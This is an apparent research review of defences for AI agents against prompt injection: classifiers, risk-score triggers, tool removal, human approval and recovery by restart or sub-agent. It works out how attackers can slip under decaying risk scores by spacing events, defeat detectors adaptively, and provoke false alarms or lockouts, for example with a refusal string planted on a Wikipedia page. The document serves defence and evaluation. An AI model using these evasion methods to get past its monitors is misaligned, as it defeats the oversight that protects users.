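| Agent | Attack success with a reviewing model | Attack success with permission checks off |
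|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero mainly reflects the Claude models' own resistance to the attacks. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, so the classifier and the injection warning had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence of what a reviewing model can add, since Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two thirds.

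Comparing the companies requires caution because the attack texts had been optimised against an older Claude model, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in both companies' browser products. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that approval fatigue makes constant prompting unsafe but wanted independent confirmation of the injection result. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report that an attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time. Willison had preferred sandboxes since auto mode's launch because their fixed restrictions on files and network access don't depend on a model's judgement.

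### Deferring to the weaker reviewer

The case for auto mode relies on evidence that people review commands badly, yet after repeated blocks auto mode asks a person to decide. The tester study is relevant here because these fallback prompts usually concern actions that the classifier would refuse. Testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If users did no better with the fallback prompts, most of the dangerous actions that reached them would run.

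AI control researchers, who study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems might work against their users, also use fallbacks that defer suspicious actions to a trusted model or a person.

One defence of auto mode's rule is that a block draws the user's attention. In the study, nothing distinguished the dangerous command from the routine prompts around it. A user in auto mode sees few prompts, and Claude Code displays a notification when it blocks an action. Fewer prompts probably wouldn't be enough on their own, because testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the improvement would have to come from the notification. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests, which is a hint that people examine some requests more closely. But a user may reject a plan simply to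 improve it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people judge an action better after learning that a model blocked it. In the nearest experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, for example by reading private messages. One group decided on every action, while another decided only on the ten that a model referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones. The first group approved 40.3% of the excessive actions and the second 46.1%, so there was no sign that selective prompting made people stricter. However, the prompts carried no warning that a model had flagged the action as doubtful, so the experiment did not test the main part of the argument.

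Yan's participants still refused more than half of the excessive actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's sessions were short, and the prompts described each action, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, in plain language. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but when a person misses a dangerous shell command, the prompt may be as much a cause as the person.

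The other defence is that people can correct false alarms. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. In the storage example, the user knows the folder belongs to the company, so they are right to approve the copy. This is plausible, but Anthropic has not published how often sessions reach a threshold, how many of those blocks are false alarms, or what users then decide. The two defences also conflict, because if nearly every fallback is a false alarm, users will learn that approving is right and will probably approve the rare real attack as well.

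A person also has limited information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. A prompt about that one action won't reveal this. Refusing doesn't always settle the matter either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A prompt that showed the earlier blocked attempts together, with the reasons, would give the user more information.

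When a person approves retrying a blocked action in Codex, the reviewing model still checks it. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can deny the action again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This makes an inattentive approval less dangerous, but it also makes some false alarms harder to correct.

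## How attackers can avoid or exploit the trigger

Anthropic publishes the number of blocks that makes auto mode ask for approval, and the designs of PRISM, ClawSentry and FIDES are also public. An attacker who knows what sets off a trigger can try to avoid it, so that the agent keeps its tools, or can set it off on purpose to stop the agent from working or to flood its user with approval requests. Making a trigger more sensitive makes it harder to avoid but easier to set off.

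### Slow attacks under a decaying score

PRISM deletes each risk entry after a fixed time, but a score can also shrink gradually. Suppose each suspicious event adds $s$ points, the score halves every $h$ minutes, and events arrive $d$ minutes apart. In a long, steady stream, the score just after an event approaches

$$s + s\,2^{-d/h} + s\,2^{-2d/h} + \dots = \frac{s}{1-2^{-d/h}}$$

The first term is the newest event, the next is the event before it after $d$ minutes of decay, and so on. The score never exceeds this value, so it stays below a threshold $T$ whenever

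$$d > h\,\log_2\frac{T}{T-s}$$

An attacker can avoid a trigger based on a decaying score by spacing out suspicious events. If each event adds 20 points, the score halves every 10 minutes and the threshold is 60, events more than about 5.9 minutes apart never set off the trigger. At one event every six minutes, the score peaks at 58.8, so an attacker could cause 80 suspicious events in an eight-hour session and the agent would keep all its tools. Four events spaced one minute apart would bring the score to 72 and set off the trigger.

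A longer half-life forces the attacker to act more slowly, but it lets false alarms accumulate. The table uses the same points and threshold.

| Half-life | Spacing that avoids the trigger | Peak score in an honest session with a false alarm every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | More than 5.9 minutes | 23 |
| 30 minutes | More than 17.5 minutes | 40 |
| 60 minutes | More than 35 minutes | 68 (above the threshold) |
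| No decay | None | Reaches 60 at the third false alarm |

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gave risk scores a half-life of six hours in a simulated company network, scoring people and machines rather than language-model agents. The system gives less weight to signals from rules that fire often, and it raises an alert only when two signals support each other or one is strong on its own. Both measures should slow the build-up of false alarms.

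A sharp cut-off has the same weakness as gradual decay. One part of ClawSentry's risk score counts only the high-risk events within a recent window, which Wang and colleagues set to five minutes in their tests. With that setting, two such events more than five minutes apart never count together.

A counter that never decays catches the slowest stream, but it also stops many long honest sessions. If 1% of harmless tool results cause a false alarm, independently of each other, a limit of three alarms would stop 32% of honest sessions with 200 tool results and 88% of those with 500. Many detectors have much higher false-alarm rates. Liu (2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*) ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool results from AgentDojo and a customer-service benchmark, and the share they flagged ranged from 0% to 93%. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo results. At that rate, an honest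 session has about a 60% chance of reaching three alarms within ten results.

The size of the limit matters as much as whether the count decays. Auto mode's total limit of twenty blocks doesn't decay, but at the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic reported, a benign session would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average to reach it. Auto mode also has a limit of three blocks in a row, so it covers bursts of blocks as well as those spread over a long session.

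### When there is little to add up

These calculations assume that every step of an attack adds 20 points, but a step that the detector misses may add almost nothing. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors on several kinds of attack. The share they missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the attacks they missed received an average attack probability of 1% or less. If a system awarded points in proportion to that probability, up to a maximum of 20, a missed attack would add at most 0.2 points on average. At that rate, it would take at least 300 missed attacks to reach 60 points, even without decay.

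Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, asked when adding up weak signals helps at all. Corll's score is a cumulative sum:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the detector's score for event $t$, and $k$ is the typical score of a harmless event, about 0.43 in the experiments. The alarm threshold for a single event was 0.50. An event scoring 0.47 is below that threshold but still adds 0.04 to the sum. Events scoring 0.42 add nothing, however many there are.

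In one test, the attacks spread instructions to leak a code repository over four steps. The sum rose more for an attack than for a harmless insertion in about 71% of pairings, though there were only four attacks and six harmless controls. In a second test, three attacks used file and download actions. None added anything to the sum, because the detector gave harmful and harmless actions about the same scores, which left no difference for accumulation to amplify.

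*HoneyRoute* (2026) offers some evidence that pacing alone doesn't defeat a session score. It describes a defence for chatbots whose own users are the attackers. The researchers had a language model write attacks that escalated very slowly, alternated between advancing and retreating, or paused for harmless talk. The defence caught all nine sessions because individual messages still looked harmful, however far apart they were. On other data, it missed one conversation, in which the harmful request never looked risky enough to trigger the defence.

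Decay settings therefore matter mainly for events that look suspicious enough to add to the risk score but not suspicious enough to act on. To make better use of such events, *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) combines the score of the riskiest message in a conversation with a measure of how persistently the other messages look risky. It adds a bonus to the score if the risk rises over three or more messages in a row, and a larger one if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. These bonuses are suited to detecting an attacker who types to a chatbot, but text planted in an agent's email can avoid them because it need not escalate or repeat itself.

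A trigger that counts requests doesn't rely on a text detector, but an attacker can avoid it by varying the requests. In a synthetic test of the Agent Control Protocol, Fernandez submitted the same borderline request ten times. The scheme sent three to a person and refused three, and the resulting cooldown blocked the other four. When each request named a slightly different resource, the scheme sent all ten to a person for a decision and never started a cooldown.

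### Adaptive attacks on detectors

Detectors have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned attacks to four injection detectors in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against three of the detectors, and 71% succeeded against the fourth, PIGuard. Combining detectors did not solve the problem. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

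The automated attacks had access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that a stranger sending an email would lack. But people in a public contest also produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors.

A session score makes some of this trial and error harder, because failed attempts on the victim's own agent raise the score. An attacker can avoid this by practising on a private copy of the same detector, and several of the detectors in both studies are free to download.

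Some attacks evade detectors even when attackers don't adapt them. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless text. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark some of whose texts were in PIGuard's training data, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. A newer detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on text that resembles agents' tool results, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a customer-service benchmark. Liu tested only fixed attacks and regards these detection rates as upper limits.

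Training the agent's own model has recently worked better. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a deliberately varied collection of attacks. Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against the three models tested, which still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. Attacks had succeeded 96% of the time against a model that Nasr and colleagues examined, which had been trained on a narrower set of attacks.

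The variety of the training attacks mattered more than their success rate. He and colleagues compared models trained against two earlier attack generators, which succeeded 69% and 33% of the time during training. A strong new attack fooled the model trained against the more successful generator in 47.5% of attempts, and the other model in 27.5%.

Catching every injection matters less when the model resists them. But resistance does little against an attacker who wants to set off the detector, because planted text can do that even if the agent ignores it.

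### Setting off the trigger on purpose

Websites have long had a similar problem with account lockout. A site that locks an account after five wrong passwords prevents an attacker from guessing thousands of them. But anyone who knows the username can enter five wrong passwords and lock out the owner. Sites reduce the damage by locking accounts only briefly, slowing down repeated attempts, or counting failures separately for each network address.

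A risk score can lock out an agent in the same way. With the earlier settings, four suspicious texts in quick succession bring the score to 80, and one more every four minutes then keeps it above the threshold of 60. The attacker may not have to send more, because a planted email can turn up in every mailbox search, and a system that scores the same text each time would keep the agent locked. Counting each text only once would prevent this.

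An attacker can set off the trigger with text that doesn't contain a working attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that detectors trained in the standard way flagged most harmless text that copied an attack's formatting. The researchers propose adding such text to the training data.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) measured how easily an attacker can provoke false alarms in chatbot safeguards. Adding about 30 characters to harmless requests made Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, reject more than 97% of them. That attack used the model's internal parameters. Without them, the rejection rate was about 85%, and it fell to 51% when the text appeared at a random position. Against GPT-4o, the rate stayed below 16%.

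The attacker in this study had to alter the template around the user's requests, for example by tricking the user into installing a malicious one. This requires more access than sending an email. The attack also worked best on short requests, but an agent's context is usually long. Zhang and colleagues tried two countermeasures, which reduced the attack's success but left the safeguard catching fewer than 30% of truly unsafe requests.

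*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that only requires planting text in a collection of documents that a model searches before answering. The text makes the model treat an honest question as dangerous and refuse it. With at most one planted text per question, GPT-4 refused 79% of the targeted questions from one collection and about 25% of those from two others. Most of the models tested date from 2023, so current ones may behave differently.

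An attacker can also stall the safeguard. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text that made reviewing models reason far longer than necessary before giving a verdict. The reviewers produced 13 to 63 times as much text, and in complete agent systems the delay grew up to 148-fold. Where several agents shared a reviewer, one poisoned document slowed the other agents too.

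If the reviewer has a time limit, the designer must decide whether to allow or block the action when the review doesn't finish. Allowing it lets an attack through, while blocking it causes the stoppage the attacker wanted. In PRISM, repeated scanner failures could push the risk score over a threshold. Auto mode's classifier should be less exposed to this attack because it doesn't read tool results.

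### A test string on a Wikipedia page

Someone stopped a real agent this way in early 2026. Anthropic had published a test string that made its Claude models stop responding, so developers could check how their software handled a refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get the string into a model's context could stop the model. The string then stayed in the conversation history and caused further refusals until someone removed it.

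*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), written by an AI agent built on Claude, describes how a person placed the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Every scheduled session that fetched the page ended without an error message. Finding the cause took twelve hours, partly because these sessions looked like ones that had timed out or crashed. The agent's operator fixed the problem by having the software replace the string before it reached the model and clearing the history that already contained it. Anthropic had changed the models' behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer works.

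The string was unusual because it produced the same result every time. An ordinary detector is less predictable, but the attack works the same way. A stranger writes text that stops the agent as soon as the agent reads it.

### Tainting a session with an email

Exposure rules, which don't use a detector, are even easier to trigger. Under the basic planner in FIDES, the agent can no longer take consequential actions once any outside email enters its context. Anyone who can email the user can therefore taint the session with a message that a search will find, even a harmless one.

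A malicious sender who taints sessions on purpose does limited additional damage, because ordinary outside mail already taints most sessions that include it, and a tainted session can't become more tainted. A company can measure the work lost to ordinary mail before it adopts the rule. The sender does most harm in sessions that would otherwise contain only trusted material. With a suspicion-based trigger, the false alarm rate on ordinary mail doesn't predict how much work the agent will lose once someone provokes alarms on purpose.

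FIDES and PRUDENTIA reduce the problem by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, so an unwanted email taints nothing while it stays hidden. But Kolluri and colleagues designed PRUDENTIA to reveal all its hidden texts as soon as the agent reads one without endorsement, reasoning that the context is already untrusted. An agent that opens a harmless newsletter may therefore also read an attacker's email. The policies still hold back any consequential call, but the email could lead the agent to request one after another, each needing the user's approval.

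A flood of requests can also make a real attack easier to carry out. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, grew less careful as the number of prompts rose. The people who run a detector can also tire of false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that an attacker could cause more of these by planting false signs of an attack in honest sessions. The detector would still recognise a real attack, but an operator who responded by raising the threshold or ignoring alarms would make the next attack easier to hide.

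### Defences and their limits

Fixed rules for the worst actions help stop attackers from avoiding or exploiting the trigger. ClawSentry rates some actions, such as using a dangerous tool on stored credentials, as critical before it calculates a score. An attacker gains nothing by spacing out such attempts, and setting off the rule blocks only the forbidden action.

This advantage shrinks if refused calls count toward another trigger. Under the Agent Control Protocol, planted text that gets the agent to request three forbidden calls can start a cooldown that blocks everything the agent requests. In auto mode, three blocked calls in a row bring up an approval prompt. A model that resists planted text does help here, because the attack works only if the agent follows the text.

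Scoring by source limits how much one attacker's text can affect the rest of the session. The system can attach risk points to a sender or website and restrict only actions that draw on that source, much as websites count failed logins by network address. The Agent Control Protocol already counts requests separately for each resource. But an attacker can get around per-source limits by using many identities. Fernandez calculates that someone who controls 1,000 agents could make up to 3,000 high-risk requests before the scheme blocked them all, because it counts refusals for each agent separately. Senders can also forge addresses, and some sources have many authors. Blocking all of Wikipedia because of one talk page would deprive the agent of a useful reference.

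The agent in the Wikipedia case lost that source for a while. Its operator first removed the task that involved Wikipedia, but the sessions kept failing.

If the application stops the agent whenever it detects an attack, every attacked task fails, even when the detector is perfect. Removing the offending text instead lets the agent continue. *FocusAgent* (2025) explores using a model to select the parts of a web page that are relevant to the task, which may remove an attack along with other irrelevant text.

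Removing suspicious content can help an attacker who wants to hide something from the agent. If one of ten emails in a search result looks malicious and the application drops the whole result, the agent also loses the nine legitimate ones, one of which may mention a deadline. Removing single passages does less damage but requires the detector to locate the attack precisely. Liu found that PIGuard gave its highest possible risk score to the message "Password updated." An agent that never receives this confirmation may try to change the password again.

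To protect the user's attention, an application might allow only three approval requests per task, but it then has to decide what happens to the fourth. If it approves the fourth automatically, an attacker can trigger three harmless requests and then get a harmful call through without review. Refusing is safer, but an attacker can use up the limit with planted text so that the application refuses what the user asked for. Kolluri and colleagues measured, without attacks, the completion rates for a limited number of interventions, so their results don't include this effect.

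Grouping requests by source would probably work better than a plain limit. If one email leads to ten requests, the application can show them together with the sender's address and let the user reject them all at once. The attacker would have to send more emails to cause more prompts, and the user would be more likely to notice that the requests were unrelated to the task.

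## When removing a tool is worth the lost work, and how it is restored

A more sensitive trigger stops more attacks but also interrupts more honest sessions. How much interruption is acceptable depends on the tool. A few false alarms are worth tolerating to keep a manipulated agent away from a bank account, but they are harder to justify when they stop an honest agent from searching the web. Researchers who studied people's access to secret documents faced the same trade-off about twenty years ago.

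### Access that depends on estimated risk

Conventional rules for classified documents give access only to people who have the right clearance and a need to know. Du and colleagues trace the alternative, in which access decisions take acceptable risk into account, to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. McGraw (2009) presented a similar idea for the US National Security Agency in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*.

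The concept paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* describes a system that would estimate the risk of a request from the person, their equipment and their surroundings, and compare it with a limit. If the risk exceeded the limit, the policy could still let "operational need" outweigh it. Troops under heavy fire, for example, may need information even though it could leak. RAdAC was meant to loosen rigid rules when the situation demanded it, whereas most agent designs use risk estimates to tighten them.

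Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, turned the idea into a formula at IBM. They define risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value. The system allows access if the risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses it if the risk is above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows access with precautions, such as keeping extra records or deducting the risk from the person's budget. In their example, a hedge fund manager sometimes needs detailed information about one stock before a large bet. Conventional rules would give the manager access to either most of the brokerage's secrets or none. A risk budget lets the manager look up any stock but prevents them from looking up every stock.

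Cheng and colleagues admit that nobody can calculate the probability of damage accurately. They propose ranking requests by how likely misuse seems and assigning higher probabilities to higher-ranked requests. They argue that every access policy is a guess about the future, so the guess may as well be explicit.

Du and colleagues report that few organisations adopted risk-based access control, perhaps because simpler rules worked well enough for people. They think it suits agents better, because agents act at machine speed and do not fear the consequences. The IBM design rewards people for using their risk budget wisely. That part doesn't carry over, because rewards, like the fear of consequences, don't influence an agent that is following a stranger's instructions.

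### The expected-loss rule

Let $p$ be the probability that someone has manipulated the session. Let $B$ be the benefit of a tool call if the session is honest, and $H$ the harm if it is not. Leaving the tool in place has an expected value of $(1-p)B - pH$, and removing it has a value of zero. Removing the tool is therefore better when $pH > (1-p)B$, or

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

$H$ is an average over all manipulated sessions, including those in which the model ignores the injection. If the agent follows 2% of injections, and following one does 5,000 times as much harm as an honest call does good, then $H$ is 100 times $B$. The operator has less reason to remove tools from a model that follows fewer injections.

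When attacks are rare, removing tools can lose too much work to be worthwhile. Du and colleagues tested AgentDojo's tool filter, which removes tools before the task starts, on the DTap benchmark. It reduced attack success from 38.7% to 11.2%, but task completion fell from 80.7% to 29.0% without attacks and from 65.7% to 27.3% under attack. If attackers target one task in a thousand, the filter is worth using only when a successful attack does about 1,900 times as much harm as a completed task does good. For RATION, the researchers' own system, the same calculation gives a factor of about 13. That figure is rough because RATION's measured loss without attacks, 0.3 percentage points, is well within the margin of error.

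### How alarms change the probability

Each alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the alarm is in a manipulated session than in an honest one:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

As an illustration, suppose attackers have manipulated 0.1% of sessions, alarms are independent, and each is 20 times likelier under attack. With $B = 1$, the rule removes three tools at different times:

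| Alarms so far | Probability of manipulation | $H=100$ (threshold 1.0%) | $H=5$ (threshold 16.7%) | $H=0.5$ (threshold 66.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Available | Available | Available |
| 1 | 2% | Removed | Available | Available |
| 2 | 29% | Removed | Removed | Available |
| 3 | 89% | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The first tool might send files to outside addresses, the second might edit a shared calendar, and the third might search the web. A tool with $H$ above 999 exceeds its threshold before any alarm, so the agent should need approval to use it from the start. This matches the practice of using fixed rules for the worst actions.

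When to remove a tool depends heavily on the starting probability. If attackers have manipulated 1% of sessions, one alarm raises the probability that a session has been manipulated to 17% and two raise it to 80%, so each tool is removed about one alarm earlier. An operator rarely knows which starting probability is closer to the truth.

The detector's quality matters as much. Its likelihood ratio is its detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. In the detector comparison described earlier, PIGuard flagged 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections at a false alarm rate of 1%, a ratio of about 2. At that ratio, even the most dangerous of the three tools would stay available until the fourth alarm. Horizon-Labs's detector caught 82.2% at the same false alarm rate, so its first alarm would raise the probability to nearly 8%.

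Asking a person is another option, but it has a cost $C$, and the person refuses only a share $q$ of harmful calls. If the person approves every honest call, asking is better than removing the tool when

$$(1-p)B - p(1-q)H - C > 0$$

With $H = 100$, $C = 0.05$ and one alarm, keeping the tool under human review is better than removing it only if the reviewer catches more than about 53% of harmful calls. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so with reviewers like them, removing the tool would be better.

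### Several alarms from one page

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the alarms are independent once we know whether the session is honest, and three alarms from one web page usually aren't. For example, if the page is an article about prompt injection that quotes several attacks, and the first quotation sets off the detector, the others probably will too, although nobody is attacking.

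How strongly a second alarm suggests manipulation depends on how much more likely it is in a manipulated session than in an honest one, given that the first has already occurred. If a second alarm from the same page follows the first in 80% of manipulated sessions and 50% of honest ones, its likelihood ratio is 1.6 instead of 20. After three such alarms, the probability of manipulation is about 5%, compared with 89% if the alarms are treated as independent. At 5%, the agent should lose its file-sending tool but keep the other two. If the agent fetches an unchanged page again and the detector always gives the same verdict on the same content, the new alarm adds no evidence.

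An operator can avoid most of this error by counting only the strongest alarm from each page or sender. But an attack spread over several passages of one page then counts only once, even if each passage adds real evidence.

### False alarms over a long session

Low error rates add up when an agent takes many actions. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Over 500 reviewed actions, that rate gives two false blocks on average, and if blocks are independent, the probability of at least one is

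$$1 - 0.996^{500} \approx 87\%$$

If a false block ended the session, only about 13% of honest 500-action sessions would finish. If it instead removed the tool for the rest of the session, the agent would have the tool for only about 215 actions on average. This is one reason Anthropic lets the agent continue after a block.

Auto mode asks a person after three blocks in a row. If the classifier's errors were independent, this would happen in only about one honest session of this length in 30,000. The real rate is probably much higher, because an agent that retries a blocked action usually runs into the same gap in the classifier's knowledge, as in the earlier example of an unfamiliar storage folder. Three alarms from one page are weak evidence for the same reason.

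An easy and reliable way to restore a tool justifies removing it earlier, because it reduces the loss from a false alarm. If restoring the tool fully removes the manipulation and the loss from restoring it is $R$, a false alarm loses $R$ instead of $B$, and the threshold for removal falls to $R/(R+H)$. With $R = 0.05$, the calendar tool should be removed after the first alarm instead of the second, and web search after the second instead of the third. The file-sending tool should be off from the start.

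### Ways to restore a tool

| Route | What happens to the suspect text | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | It stays in the context with a trusted label | One decision per text | The user misses a planted instruction, and later calls run without further checks |
| Expiry | It stays in the context | Waiting time | The attacker's text still influences the agent when the tool returns |
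| Approval | It stays in the context | One decision per call | An inattentive person approves a harmful call |
| New session | It disappears with the old context | Repeated work | The agent loads poisoned notes or reads the same text again |
| Sub-agent with a clean context | Only the first agent has read it | Extra model calls and lost detail | The message between the agents carries the attacker's instruction or false facts |
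| Deletion of suspect content | The application removes it, and work continues | Extra model calls | The application misses a passage or deletes something the task needs |

Endorsement, expiry and approval leave the attacker's text in the model's context. *SPILLWAY* (2026) gives a reason to remove that text even when a policy blocks every harmful call. Once an injection is in the context, the model may keep pursuing the attacker's goal and leave the user's request undone.

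Text that stays in the context also has more chances to take effect. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured attack success against an undefended agent in AgentDojo tasks with four tool calls. The success rate was 60.5% when the injection arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and zero with the fourth. They attribute the difference to the model rereading the injection at every step. However, a late injection also leaves the attacker fewer steps to act, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

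### Deleting the suspect content

The best evidence for deleting instructions from tool results comes from *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Each time a tool returns data, AgentSentry reruns the model on copies of the context without executing any calls. Some copies contain the original tool result, and others contain a version without its instruction-like text. If the model plans the call only when that text is present, AgentSentry deletes the instructions, keeps the facts and has the model choose its next step again.

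Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that used the same detection but ended the task at the first alarm. They ran 560 attacks on AgentDojo's workspace suite, with Qwen3-Max as the agent.

| Response to an alarm | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 55.4% |
| Delete the instructions and continue | 0% | 92.3% |

In this test, deletion saved 207 tasks with no loss of protection, while stopping at the alarm completed fewer tasks than having no defence. However, deletion required extra model runs, which raised the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds.

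Removing an injected instruction may not be enough, because the agent may already have written down a plan to follow it. When the agent requests a consequential tool call, *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the user's request and each tool result contributed to that decision. If a tool result contributed more than the user's request, a model rewrites the result to remove the instructions, and CausalArmor replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder. Attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time when the reasoning was replaced and 1.75% when it was not, and task completion was about the same.

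Zhang and colleagues measured higher rates when they tested CausalArmor with other models and attacks. Attacks succeeded 12% to 13% of the time, and CausalArmor intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks. Their own system intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Each team's system did best in its own evaluation, so operators should test both on the agent they plan to use.

AgentSentry did worse in longer sessions. In 96 workflows with delayed triggers, poisoned memory or attacks spread over many documents, 11 attacks succeeded. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless workflows. Zhang and colleagues then designed attacks against AgentSentry, and it stopped 17 of the 19 that worked on the undefended agent. In the other two, the attacker supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so the text contained no instruction for AgentSentry to remove.

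### Starting a new session

A new session removes the old context entirely, including passages that a detector missed. It also removes the agent's useful results, so more work is lost the longer the agent has been working. Restarting from a saved checkpoint can preserve some of that work if the checkpoint dates from before the attack.

*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a recovery with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent read a software advisory to which an attacker had added a notice asking it to include its current work in its next request. In all ten trials, the unprotected agent's saved state still contained the notice after the attack, so it could influence later work. The ElephantAgent system keeps a tamper-evident history of saved states outside the agent's computer. Once an auditor identifies the last clean state, the system can restore it and verify that nobody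 has altered it. It restored the clean state in every trial. Someone still has to determine when the attack began, because a checkpoint saved too late already contains the attack.

Restoring an old state can also bring back permissions that the user has withdrawn. In another of the team's tests, a memory file first listed an outside service as approved for reviewing code, and a later version barred that service from confidential work. An attacker with access to the agent's storage put the old version back, and the unprotected agent sent confidential code to the service in all ten trials. With five existing defences, the same leak occurred in seven to ten of the ten trials. The old file contained no malicious text, so scanning it would not have revealed a problem. ElephantAgent prevented the leak every time by checking that the file was the latest authorised version. An operator who deliberately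 rolls an agent back faces the same danger, and should restore the agent's work but not its old permissions.

### How saved memory carries the manipulation over

Many agents keep notes, files or memories that outlast a session. Ding and colleagues warn that text written to memory in one ordinary interaction can take effect much later, when the attacker and the original context are gone. The content of a deleted record may also survive in a summary the agent made from it.

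Suppose an agent reads an attacker's email at 10:01 and, at 10:03, saves a note listing the attacker's address as the manager's new one. At 10:06 an alarm triggers the removal of the agent's sending tool, and the user starts a new session. The agent gets the tool back, loads the note as its own memory and sends the next report to the attacker. The suspicious email is not in the new context, and the note looks like any other contact detail.

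To make a restart safe, the application therefore has to either discard or label everything the agent saved after the first untrusted text arrived. Discarding all of it is simple but loses legitimate work. The alternative is to store a label with each note, as NeuroTaint does, so that the note is still treated as untrusted when a new session loads it. Files need the same treatment, because if a manipulated coding agent has written instructions into a project's documentation, every later session that reads it is exposed to them.

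### Handing the action to a clean sub-agent

A sub-agent with a clean context can take the consequential action while the agent that read the suspect text keeps only harmless tools. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this division on an email task. One agent reads the mail and writes a summary, which is all that the agent with the sending tool receives. Their 649 test attacks had all succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini.

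| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| Single agent with structured summaries | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents with structured summaries | 0 |

Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the structured summaries, so the second agent often received some of the attacker's material but did not act on it. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to work even after being summarised, and they report no task completion rates. The comparison also somewhat overstates the defence's effect, because they selected attacks that had worked once. Models vary from run to run, so some of those attacks would have failed on a second attempt even without a defence.

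AgentSys separates contexts more finely by having the main agent start a worker for each tool call. The worker may return only values that fit a predefined format. Isolation alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and additional checks reduced it to 0.78%. The full system completed 64.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. Keeping contexts clean therefore does not have to reduce task completion, perhaps because the main agent has less irrelevant text to read.

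Both systems separate the agents before anything suspicious happens. Using a sub-agent to restore a tool after an alarm would probably work less well, because the agent that hands over the task may already be under the attacker's control. Anthropic describes this problem in Claude Code, where the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a sub-agent, so any task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the sub-agent starts. After an alarm, it would be safer for the application to give the sub-agent the user's original request and pass on only the specific values it needs.

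*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that none of the agents it studied had a deliberate policy for isolating contexts. Some separation occurred by accident when an agent summarized a long context. The paper suggests running each skill in a fresh context with narrowly defined capabilities.

### Undoing what the agent has already done

Restoring an agent's tools does not reverse its earlier actions. Zhang and colleagues' model of an agent separates its internal context from the outside world, and returning to an earlier context leaves the outside world unchanged. If the agent sent a contract to an attacker before the alarm, the attacker still has it after a restart.

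Edits to project files under version control are easy to reverse. Other effects are harder to undo. An agent can cancel a meeting, but the guests have already seen the invitation. A bank might not return a payment. Nobody can make a leaked password secret again, though its owner can replace it. In their survey, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability".

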